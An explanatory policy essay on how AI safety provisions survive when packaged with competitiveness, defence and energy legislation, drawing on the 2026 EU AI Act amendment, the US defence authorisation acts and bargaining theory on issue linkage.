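# How bundling AI safety rules with industrial, climate and security policy affects which rules survive

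## What is bundled, and how a safety rule's survival is measured

In July 2026 the European Union changed its AI Act, the law that has set rules for AI systems across the bloc since 2024. The Act puts extra duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, or as safety parts of regulated products. The first of these duties were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to August 2028 for the products. The same regulation banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In the final vote, the European Parliament voted on both changes as a single text and passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*.

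Governments often put AI safety rules in defence bills, budget bills, competitiveness programmes and five-year plans, next to matters that have little to do with safety. Political scientists call it issue linkage when negotiators make agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. A package is a set of provisions that lawmakers accept or reject as a whole, and the partner agenda is the other policy goal in it, such as the competitiveness of European companies. Some safety rules survive such packages intact and some are dropped. Many are diluted, which means they stay in the law but are narrowed, delayed, made voluntary or made harder to enforce.

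### Types of safety rule and who bears them

A safety provision is any rule, binding or voluntary, that aims to reduce harm from AI. Provisions differ in what they require and who must carry them out. European law calls the two main responsible parties providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems in their own work.

| Type | What it demands | Who bears it |
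|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content | Providers, and deployers who publish deepfakes |
| Incident reports | Telling an authority about serious harm | Mostly providers |
| Audits | An outside check of a company's systems or procedures | The company under audit, which usually pays |
| Tests before release | Evidence that a system meets set criteria before it reaches users | Providers, or a public buyer that tests for itself |
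| High-risk duties | Risk management, data quality, logs, documentation, human oversight | Providers, including makers of regulated products; lighter duties for deployers |
| Prohibitions | No sale or no use | Providers and deployers |
| Liability | Compensation after harm | Whichever developer, deployer or manufacturer a court finds responsible |

It matters who bears the burden of a rule, because those people are usually the ones who bargain over it. The same rule can also burden two groups very differently. Lawyers at the firm Covington explain on their blog Inside Privacy that a provider breaks the nudification ban by selling a system built to make such images, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by setting out to make the images. The burden can also be split. For some high-risk systems supervised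 by the EU's AI Office, the Commission runs the pre-release assessment and the provider pays the fees.

Safety rules differ in how much they demand, as well as in who bears the burden. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the file, called the ban's cost to most AI providers minimal because they already block such images. Grok, the chatbot on X, was an exception and was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women. High-risk duties require a great deal of documentation and testing from companies that never meant any harm, which gives those companies a reason to fight them. In a negotiation, a prohibition may well be easier to agree to than a high-risk duty, so it would be a mistake to treat one new ban as making up for one delayed duty.

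### What the partner agendas want from AI policy

AI safety rules are most often bundled with three other agendas, the first of which is industrial competitiveness. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) places the AI amendment in a simplification agenda meant to make European business more competitive. In practice, this means later deadlines, fewer overlapping rules and less paperwork for smaller firms. These changes don't necessarily reduce safety. Companies also benefit from a single set of rules across 27 countries and from technical standards that define exactly what compliance requires.

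National security policy aims for AI that works, that rivals cannot steal or sabotage, and that doesn't come from an adversary. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 has provisions for all three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act bars the Pentagon from using systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets up a team to write a framework for assessing AI models, and requires the National Security Agency to produce guidance on defending AI against theft. These are safety rules of a sort, but they mainly apply to the military, the spy agencies and their suppliers, and members of the public who use chatbots get little direct benefit from them.

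Climate and energy policy concerns AI mostly because data centres use so much electricity. Climate officials want data centres to disclose their consumption, waste less and run on clean electricity, while energy planners want to know how much load is coming and where. A small clause in the 2026 defence act, for example, makes the Pentagon consider energy needs when it installs data centres on military bases. This agenda overlaps less with AI safety than the other two do, though officials in both fields might want to know, for different reasons, who is running very large computing sites.

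### Four ways of joining matters

The tightest way to bundle a safety rule with another policy is to put both in one legal text, so that a legislator who wants one part must also accept the rest. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a US draft of this kind. The draft would displace (preempt) state laws on AI development for three years and extend a law on sharing cyberthreat information through fiscal 2035. Congress had earlier left the cyberthreat law's renewal out of the 2026 defence act, and the law expired on 30 January 2026.

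A trade can also span separate texts, with one side voting for a bill now in return for its own bill, or a promised rule, later. The trade is most vulnerable in the time between the two. The EU's 2026 amendment does something similar. It removes AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct reach and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. How well the law will cover AI in machinery depends on those requirements.

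Governments can also make payments, purchases or licences conditional on the recipient meeting a safety requirement. The 2026 defence act orders security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. Another section limits funds for a command-and-control programme until the defence secretary submits a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Such conditions can work quickly, but they apply only to those who want the money.

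The loosest form of bundling is a shared justification without a trade. For example, a minister defends a safety rule as good for exports, but nobody gives anything up for it and neither goal depends on the other. People can easily mistake this for a bargain. Even a shared legal text doesn't prove there was one, since lawmakers sometimes combine measures for convenience. As a rough test, the link had little effect if the safety rule would have passed in the same form without the other measure.

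### How packages are made

Two legislative vehicles in the US Congress matter most here. The first is budget reconciliation, a fast track for laws that change spending, revenue or the debt limit. Both chambers adopt a budget resolution that gives named committees dollar targets, the committees write provisions to meet them, and Congress generally combines the results in one bill. The Senate may debate that bill for only 20 hours, so its backers do not need the three-fifths majority normally required to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 such bills since 1980, of which 24 became law. The Senate adopted another resolution with such targets on 23 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026).

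A bill on the reconciliation fast track is subject to the Byrd rule, a set of six tests for matter that does not belong in a budget bill. Two of the tests are hard for safety rules to pass. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if the change is merely incidental to its other purposes. A plain duty on companies to test their AI models would probably fail the first of these. When a senator objects and the presiding officer agrees, the Senate strikes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Reconciliation is therefore an unusual kind of package, because a safety rule can be removed without putting the bill at risk or taking away anything its supporters wanted from it.

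The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is not subject to the Byrd rule. It sets military policy and authorises spending, although other bills provide the money. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row with a defence authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the 2026 act made it 65. Legislators feel bound to enact it, which makes it a must-pass bill, and members use it to pass riders, which are measures on other subjects that belong to other committees. The House and Senate each write a version, and a conference committee usually settles the differences. The committee's public explanatory statement lists the provisions dropped at that stage under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted".

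Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill had passed the full House and the Senate's armed services committee by mid-October 2026. Advocates were trying to add safety rules to the bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for it to limit how the Pentagon develops AI for military use.

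In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws. An omnibus is a proposal, or a batch of proposals, that amends several existing laws together. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a final text in private meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and Council must both approve it. The AI amendment went through quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Bundling may also affect who handles a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft from February, went to a group of officials with "Simplification"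 in its name.

In China, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopts recommendations for each five-year plan, the State Council (the cabinet) turns them into a detailed outline, and the National People's Congress approves it. The plan gives ministries and provinces their priorities but puts few direct duties on an AI company. Those duties come from laws and from rules issued by ministries and agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China. Several bodies often sign one rule, as seven did for the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. China has no close equivalent of a contested floor vote on a package. Much of the bargaining takes place inside the party and among ministries, so outsiders can compare a draft with the final rule but can rarely see who gave up what.

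### Five steps of survival

A rule that makes it into law still has a long way to go. Survival means how much of a safety provision remains at each of five steps:

1. Text: the adopted law still contains the rule, in binding words.
2. Scope: the rule still covers the systems and companies that its drafters had in mind.
3. Start date: the rule applies when they planned.
4. Enforcement: an authority has the staff, powers and penalties to act on it.
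5. Practice: companies do something differently.

Changing one verb can weaken a rule at the first step, even if the rule stays in the law. The AI Act used to require companies to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough, but the 2026 version requires them to "take measures to support" that understanding. Losses at one step can also lead to losses at another. Under the European Union's amending law, a provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. A later start therefore probably leaves more systems outside the rule until their makers redesign them.

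Member states had a separate deadline, 2 August 2025, to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Some governments may have been slow to report, but a company in a country without a working authority faces little risk of being penalised under the Act. Packages can also strengthen enforcement. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also added fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that withhold technical information from firms that adapt their systems for high-risk uses.

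The last step is the hardest to measure because it means comparing what companies did with what they would have done anyway. The nudification ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Guidelines on the ban are still in draft, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. If Gregorová is right that most providers already block these images, near-perfect compliance next year would be weak evidence that the ban worked. Better evidence would be whether the few providers that did not block them have started to.

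Counting adopted provisions can make a rule look successful even when it doesn't change what companies do. Suppose a parliament adds an audit rule to a bill that subsidises data centres. The rule requires every developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, to have an outside auditor check its safety testing once a year. The wording survives the negotiations unchanged and covers all five companies that build such models. But to win over the subsidy's backers, negotiators delay the start by two years. The regulator gets six staff and no right to examine the models, and companies may choose their own auditors. The first reports find no problems at any of the five companies, but the auditors have only read the companies' own documents and run no tests. Each company releases its next model exactly as it would have without the rule.

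### What decides the result

People who study or lobby for these rules disagree about why some are put into practice and others are dropped in committee. Some point to the vehicle, arguing that a bill that has to pass will carry a safety rule that could never have passed alone. If they are right, the same rule should do well in a defence bill and badly as a bill of its own. Others point to the partner agenda, expecting industrial goals to crowd out costly safety duties, or a security agenda to preserve only the rules that serve it. If they are right, two safety rules in the same vehicle should fare differently, depending on how each affects the partner agenda.

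A third answer is that outside events matter most. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a pending US bill on frontier models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. If so, new safety language should appear soon after incidents, whatever stage the budget and defence bills have reached, and as readily in stand-alone bills as in packages.

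## What bargaining theory predicts when issues are joined

A legislator who dislikes an AI audit rule may still vote for it if the same bill contains something the legislator wants more. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of exchange since the 1970s, mostly in treaties and trade talks. Their work suggests that some safety rules will do well in packages and others badly.

### Why negotiators link issues

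Most of the well-known linkage proposals of the 1970s looked like attempts by strong countries to extend their power from one area to another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, added a second motive from the economics of exchange. Two countries with different priorities can both gain if each gives way on the issue it cares less about.

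In principle, governments could compensate each other for concessions with cash instead of linking issues. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) notes that they rarely pay each other directly, so they offer concessions on other policies. Similarly, a committee chair can't pay legislators to support an audit rule, but can add faster permitting to the same bill to attract their votes.

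Linkage can also work through threats. Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) analysed both kinds using simple games with two players and two choices each. Davis's *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001) gives the example of a US government that wants freer trade and threatens to close its own market to get it. The problem is that carrying out the threat would hurt the United States itself. A senator who supports the annual defence bill but threatens to hold it up until it includes an audit rule has the same problem, and colleagues may well refuse, expecting the senator to back down.

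Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), was more interested in what connects the issues. In a tactical linkage, only a negotiator's wish for leverage connects them. In a substantive linkage, the parties have come to believe that they can't solve one problem without dealing with the other. Haas also described a middle case, fragmented linkage, in which the parties share a broad goal but aren't sure how its parts fit together. An audit rule tied to data-centre permits would be a tactical linkage. A rule on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, tied to a rule on protecting those models from theft, could be a substantive one, since officials might want to know which models are worth guarding. The difference matters after the bargain is over, because a tactical link gives the other side no reason to keep the rule once it has received what it bargained for.

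### A worked example

Suppose a legislature has two blocs, and neither can pass a bill without the other. The safety bloc wants a rule that makes AI developers hire outside auditors. The growth bloc wants faster permits for data centres. The table shows what each bloc gains or loses compared with current law.

| Measure or package | Safety bloc | Growth bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rule | +6 | −2 |
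| Faster permits | −2 | +5 |
| Audit rule and permits | +4 | +3 |
| Preemption of state AI laws | −3 | +3 |
| All three | +1 | +6 |

If the measures are voted on separately, the audit rule fails because the growth bloc would lose 2, and the permits fail because the safety bloc would lose 2. Combining them in one bill leaves the safety bloc 4 better off and the growth bloc 3 better off, so both vote for the bill even though neither has changed its mind about either measure.

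Now suppose the permits will pass anyway, perhaps because they are in a budget bill that already has the votes. The growth bloc gets +5 if it does nothing and +3 if it accepts the package, so it refuses the audit rule. The package is still better for everyone than current law, but if the talks fail, the growth bloc now gets the permits without the audit rule instead of current law.

The growth bloc now wants more than 2 in return for accepting the audit rule. Preemption of state AI laws is worth 3 to it, so adding preemption to the package gives it +6, more than the +5 it would get without a deal. The safety bloc gets only +1, but it accepts too, because without a deal the permits would pass alone and leave it with −2.

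The audit rule is identical in both packages, and the two blocs' combined gain is 7 each time. But the no-deal outcome changed, and it determines what the safety bloc must concede to get the rule. The bloc first got the rule in exchange for the permits. Once the permits were certain to pass anyway, it had to accept an extra measure that made it worse off by 3. It would have accepted any such loss below 6, the full value of the audit rule.

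Offering a weaker audit rule would not have helped the safety bloc in this example. Once the permits are secure, the growth bloc rejects any rule that leaves it even slightly worse off, unless it gets something in return. While the permits still depended on the deal, it would have accepted a loss of nearly 5 from the rule. Real blocs don't know each other's numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it.

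The order of decisions matters for the same reason. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which countries bargain over trade and global pollution. Exporters of pollution-intensive goods want a binding commitment to free trade first, because it would indirectly commit them to pollute more and so strengthen their position in later environmental talks. Importers want to settle both issues together. A growth bloc should likewise prefer to settle permits first and discuss audits later.

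### Who decides what goes in the package

Negotiators can also change which issues and parties a negotiation includes. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding or removing an issue can create or destroy a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that every side prefers to no deal. It can also help one side at the other's expense. In the first package above, the safety bloc gained 4. If a committee chair adds a measure that leaves the safety bloc 5 worse off, that bloc ends up at −1 and votes against the whole bill, and the growth bloc loses its permits.

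Adding parties can also make agreement easier or harder. In an example from Sebenius, the owner of a risky business wants more than a cautious buyer will pay. The buyer brings in partners, each of whom carries a smaller share of the risk, and together they can offer more. In this model, if the buyer is twice as averse to risk as the seller, three equal partners are enough to make a sale possible. But a new party with a veto can make agreement impossible if it wants something the others can't give up.

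The outcome of joining issues depends heavily on who writes the proposal. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a president who negotiates with a foreign government and needs Congress to agree. If two policies are handled separately, Congress would veto any change to one and the foreign government would veto any change to the other. By proposing changes to both at once, the president can get exactly the result they want on each without either vetoing the deal. Congress might have preferred a different package, but it can't propose one.

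The president can also use this power to keep issues apart. Between 1969 and 1972, Richard Nixon obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by linking them to the return of US-occupied Okinawa. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he resisted all efforts to link trade and security in those cases. So the people who control a bill may keep a safety rule out of a package even when the votes for a deal exist, because they don't want that deal.

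### How a package recruits supporters

In the worked example the blocs' interests are fixed, but in practice a package can change who lobbies. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, made this argument about farm trade, where farmers lobby hard against imports and hardly anyone lobbies hard for them. Manufacturers who export cars or machines normally have no reason to care about the tariff on beef, but they have a reason to lobby for opening the beef market if their own trade deal depends on it. In the same way, a company that builds data centres and has no opinion about AI audits might start to care about them if its permits depended on them.

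This works only if the exporters believe the issues will stay linked. If they expect negotiators to drop the farm chapter and sign the rest, they have no need to lobby for farm liberalization. According to Davis, institutions make the link believable when the formal agenda ties the issues together and governments then act in ways that show they intend to keep them tied.

Two rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization, show the difference between separate and joined deals. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s ended in ten agreements that countries could choose whether to join. The Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994) was a "single undertaking" from the start, meaning countries had to accept the whole package. Latin American delegations walked out of a 1990 meeting because the rich countries would not agree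 to serious farm reform, and in 1991 the GATT's director-general put everything into one draft text. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged its government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports, a very painful concession. By contrast, at a 1998 meeting of Asia-Pacific countries, where each government could open its markets at its own pace, Japanese business stayed largely silent and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

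Legislative packages vary in the same way. A defence bill that comes to a single final vote resembles the Uruguay Round. A budget bill is closer to the Tokyo Round if the Senate can use the Byrd rule to strike a safety rule and keep everything else. Industries that want the rest of the bill then have little reason to defend the safety rule.

### Links that last after the vote

The economist Giovanni Maggi, whose 2016 review Conconi follows, distinguishes joining issues in a negotiation from two other forms of linkage. With enforcement linkage, breaking a promise in one area brings punishment in another. For example, the European Union can withdraw trade preferences from a developing country that violates international conventions on forced labour. With participation linkage, governments use the benefits of one agreement, or the threat of sanctions, to get other governments to join a second,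 as in proposals for climate clubs that put tariffs on non-members. A domestic version might offer federal data-centre money only to states that adopt a common audit rule.

Enforcement linkage can strengthen a weak safety rule by attaching a stronger rule's penalty to it. Suppose that skipping an audit saves a developer 4 and the fine is 3, so the developer skips it. Breaking the conditions of a data-centre permit would save the same developer 2 and cost it 6, so it keeps to those conditions. If either breach triggers both penalties, any breach costs 9. Skipping the audit still saves only 4, and breaking both rules saves only 6, so the developer complies with both. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power.

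The method fails without slack. If the permit conditions were as weakly enforced as the audit rule, with a saving of 4 and a penalty of 3, breaking both would save 8 and the penalty would be only 6. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved more generally in 1990 that when issues are alike and independent, linking the punishments raises the temptation to cheat as much as the penalty. Linking may also weaken the stronger rule. Conconi cites a model by Nuno Limão in which linking independent policies improves cooperation on one but reduces it on the other.

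A package can easily have negotiation linkage and nothing more. In the worked example, one bill contains the audit rule and the permits, but a developer that skips its audits keeps its permits. The growth bloc also keeps what it wanted if the audit regulator runs out of money, so it has no reason to vote for the regulator's budget the following year. The rule would still be in the law but lost at the enforcement step.

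### The vote-trading paradox

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that a series of vote trades can leave every legislator worse off, even though each trade benefits both legislators who make it. This can happen because each trade also affects the other legislators.

Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, each sponsor two bills. Every bill is worth +3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the other two, so all six fail by two votes to one. Then A and B each agree to vote for one of the other's bills. Both bills pass, giving A and B a net gain of 1 each, while C loses 4. B and C then make the same kind of trade, as do A and C, and all six bills pass. Each legislator has gained 1 from each of two trades and lost 4 from the third, and is 2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

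If A refuses to trade, B and C can still trade with each other, and A then loses 4 instead of 2. The three can avoid these losses only if they all agree not to trade, and each would be tempted to break that agreement.

Vote trading doesn't always end this way. If each bill were worth +5 to its sponsor, the same three trades would leave everyone 2 ahead. The result depends on how much those outside each trade lose, and the traders have no reason to count those losses. In the audit rule example, the combined gain of 7 includes only the two blocs' gains. It leaves out the effects on people who live near the new data centres and people whose state laws would disappear. Conconi describes a similar problem in trade. A large country that offers a small one a tariff discount in return for better labour standards may raise its tariffs on all other countries, because that makes the discount worth more.

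Vote trading could also weaken safety rules. For example, most legislators might support a duty on high-risk AI systems in general, while each wants an exemption for one industry at home. If they trade votes on two exemptions at a time, each trade weakens the rule only slightly, but the rule may end up covering so few systems that even the legislators who won exemptions regret the result.

### The evidence from alliances and farm trade

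Most treaty data sets contain only successful negotiations, so they can't show whether linkage helps negotiators agree. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) adds data on failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 to existing data on the alliances that states formed. It then uses matching to compare negotiations where someone offered trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones where nobody did. Trade offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, gives the increase from economic offers as 36 percentage points.

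That is a large effect from a small number of cases. Across the longer period from 1815 to 1945, the data include 308 negotiations, of which 127 failed, and negotiators offered trade or aid in only 20. Historians may also have failed to record some offers in talks that failed. Allowing for those missing offers lowers the largest possible effect to 23 points. Before 1860, when European governments were less keen on free trade, offers of trade seem to have made agreement less likely, though the sample is tiny. This fits the theory, since a concession that the other side doesn't value shouldn't make agreement more likely.

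Matching also can't correct for factors that nobody recorded. If diplomats mostly offered trade to partners who were about to sign anyway, some of the 36 points comes from their choice of partners rather than from the offer itself. Mebane and Poast (2013) later developed a way to check how much results depend on assumptions about data that are missing or not randomly assigned, in *Causal Inference without Ignorability*.

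The dissertation also looks at whether allies kept their promises, which is closer to the later steps of survival. It examines buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and are especially likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often. Linkage seems able to strengthen a commitment after the signing, at least when the benefits last as long as the alliance.

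Davis's 2001 working paper analyses many more cases, 267 from US farm-trade talks with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999, each about one product or group of products. It sorts the outcomes into no, minor or major liberalisation, and scores linkage from 0, for talks about farm goods alone, to 3, for packages like the Uruguay Round. It controls for other influences such as threats, budget growth and economic growth. Moving from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points for Japan, give or take 11, and by 41 points for the EU.

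Threats had less effect than linkage. The strongest US threats raised the probability of major liberalisation in Japan by 38 percentage points, and they worked mainly when the ruling party had a comfortable majority. They had no reliable effect in Europe. A ruling that Japan had broken GATT rules raised the probability by 66 points, nearly as much as the strongest linkage, although such rulings made no clear difference in the EU.

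The paper's main weakness is how it measures linkage. The score records the forum in which governments met, but captures little of who offered what. About 47 of the cases come from the Uruguay Round, so anything else unusual about that round could look like an effect of linkage. Counting each product separately also makes the number of independent bargains seem larger than it was. The paper measures the outcome by what governments agreed to do, which corresponds roughly to the text of a law, and not by what happened afterwards. Japan's government also gave rural areas a package worth $6 billion when it ratified the Uruguay Round's farm agreement, so the deal imposed on farmers came with substantial financial support.

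Together, the two studies make it likely that linking issues can get a hard-to-win concession into an agreement. They are much weaker evidence about AI laws, because each government in trade talks can walk away, whereas a legislative majority can sometimes pass its favourite measure without the minority's help. The minority then has much less to bargain with, as the worked example shows.

### The case against linkage

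Most international agreements deal with one subject at a time, which is odd if linkage works so well. One explanation is that large negotiations are slow and expensive. Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, recounts an argument by Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis about an environmental agreement and a trade agreement, each with four possible combinations of strategies. Negotiators must consider eight combinations if they handle the agreements separately and sixteen if they join them. They may also lack expertise in some of the subjects being joined. Someone who has spent a career on electricity permits probably can't judge whether an audit of an AI model is any good, and may agree to wording that favours AI companies.

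This objection is stronger for treaties than for must-pass bills. Congress assembles a defence bill every year whether or not anyone adds an AI rule, so one more provision adds little to the work of negotiating it. But it also gives legislators more to read, so they are likely to examine each provision less carefully.

Another objection to joint agreements is that they can be riskier when circumstances change. Ngo Van Long and colleagues, whose 2022 model Vaaßen extends, assume that a country can't leave one half of a joint agreement and keep the other. If one half turns out badly, the country must either keep it or give up the good half too, so separate agreements are often safer. Vaaßen finds that shocks that hit both countries at once make joint agreements even less attractive.

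Unlike parties to a treaty, a legislature can repeal part of a law and keep the rest. A growth bloc that regrets the audit rule can try to remove it later without giving back the permits, and data centres are hard to remove once built. The safety bloc has no equivalent way to take back what it conceded, so a legislative package is riskier for it than a treaty with the same terms.

Linkage can create opponents as well as allies. Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, studied links between trade and environmental policy. She found that groups that use ties outside their own country to press for enforcement support linkage, while groups without such ties tend to oppose it. Some AI safety advocates might similarly reject a package if they expect to have no influence over how officials enforce it.

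Linked provisions may also be mostly symbolic. Conconi reports a comparison by Horn and colleagues of 14 trade agreements signed by the EU and 14 signed by the United States. The EU's agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's remit, such as labour and environmental standards, but many of the EU's obligations were not legally enforceable. Horn and colleagues called this "legal inflation". Negotiators can use unenforceable provisions to satisfy a group while conceding little, and this would probably work on AI safety groups too.

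### Predictions

If the theory is broadly right, the following should hold for AI safety rules.

1. Safety rules keep the most force when the partner agenda can't pass without the safety bloc's votes. When it can, a costly safety rule drops out or comes with a visible payment, such as preemption. A costly rule that survives with neither the votes nor a payment behind it is evidence against the theory.

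2. Within the same package, rules that cost the partner agenda's supporters little keep their scope and start date, while expensive duties become narrower, later or voluntary. Comparing two rules in one bill is a good test because the vehicle and the political moment are the same for both.

3. A rule that the partner agenda needs for its own purposes outlasts the bargain. It stays in force even when safety advocates lose influence. Rules with only a tactical connection are among the first to go when lawmakers reopen the law.

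4. Safety rules do better when they take effect at the same time as the measure that paid for them. If the permits start now and the audits start in two years, the growth bloc has two years in which to change its mind at no cost.

5. Riders that legislators can strike without endangering the rest of a bill disappear more often than riders in a bill with a single final vote. They also attract less support from industries that want the rest of the bill, and lobbying records might show this.

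6. Companies comply more when a breach puts a permit, subsidy or government contract at risk than when it brings only a small fine. The comparison should include companies that don't need the permit or the money, since the link gives them no extra reason to comply.

7. The payment for a safety rule falls mostly on people outside the bargain, or on opponents of the majority. In *Linkage Diplomacy*, a study of the Anglo-Japanese alliance between 1902 and 1923, Davis argues that governments are more likely to offer economic side payments in areas that don't harm the ruling party's key interests. In an AI package, that would mean concessions at the expense of state governments or foreign companies more often than of the majority's own supporters.

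8. Bigger packages contain more safety provisions, but a smaller share of them have a regulator, a deadline and a penalty. If the share stays the same as packages grow, the sceptics are wrong about legal inflation, at least for AI.

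## The view that packages carry safety rules into law

Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, but it passes a defence authorisation act every year. So many people who want federal AI rules try to put them in that act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, "most successful federal lawmaking" on AI "has occurred within the annual defense bill".

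### Why a safety rule might need a larger bill

A safety rule is hard to pass alone because its benefits are spread thinly. If an audit rule makes a serious AI accident slightly less likely, everybody gains a little, but hardly anybody will write to a senator about it. The companies that would have to pay for the audits have a clearer reason to fight the rule. Senator Jim Banks says that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill on chip exports (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

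Putting a rule in the defence bill makes the rule harder to vote against. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 supports $1.15 trillion in defence funding and a 3.6% pay rise for all members of the military, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. A senator who dislikes one AI provision has to decide whether to vote against all of that. The president faces a similar choice about whether to sign the bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who points out that Donald Trump wants more defence spending and continued funding for the Iran war. West expects Trump to have to sign "almost anything that is part of that defense bill".

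The defence bill also has a deadline, whereas senators can disagree over a stand-alone bill for years. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill ran into trouble in September 2026 over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely route to action that year. Negotiators on a defence bill have to settle such a dispute by the end of the conference, even if they do so by dropping the provision.

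The size of the bill may also help safety rules pass. Kraus notes that AI provisions buried in the 1,259 pages of the fiscal 2026 act may get less news coverage. Less coverage is bad for public debate, but it gives opponents less time to notice a rule and organise against it.

Kraus's observation can't settle the matter, because it leaves out the AI rules that legislators tried and failed to put in defence bills. Rules about military AI would also naturally end up in a military bill, whether or not that won them extra votes. At least one AI rule has passed alone. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The victims were easy to identify and no large company wanted to defend the images, so the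 rule didn't need to be part of a larger bill to pass.

### The defence act for fiscal 2026

The act that Trump signed in December 2025 is the best evidence for the view. Seven of its sections deal with AI safety or security. The table draws on Kraus and the Congressional Research Service.

| Section | What it orders | Whom it binds | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI the Pentagon uses, covering risks such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | The Pentagon | Indirect |
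| 1513 | Physical and cyber security standards for AI the Pentagon buys | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Suppliers must meet the standards |
| 1533 | A framework for assessing AI models | The Pentagon | The Pentagon assesses major systems it uses |
| 1535 | A steering committee on future AI | Senior defence officials | None directly |
| 6601 | Guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other countries | The National Security Agency | Advice they can use |
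| 6602 | Records of how safe, effective and lawful each agency's AI systems are | Intelligence agencies | Possible new contract terms |
| 6603 | Testing standards for common uses of AI, based on risk | Intelligence agencies | Indirect |

None of these sections requires a company to do anything before it releases a model to the public. Section 1513 comes closest to regulating developers, because its standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. The other six mostly assign work to officials.

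Section 1533 is probably the most demanding. Its framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the department will use it to assess all its major AI systems. However, section 218 of the same act creates an alternative route for testing new software, meant to "enhance agility". Pentagon officials will have to decide how much testing an AI system needs when both sections apply to it.

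Section 1535 is more unusual because its committee has to forecast how AI will develop, study what adversaries are doing, write policies to reduce the risks and plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The final act doesn't define it, so the committee has more room to decide which systems count as AGI.

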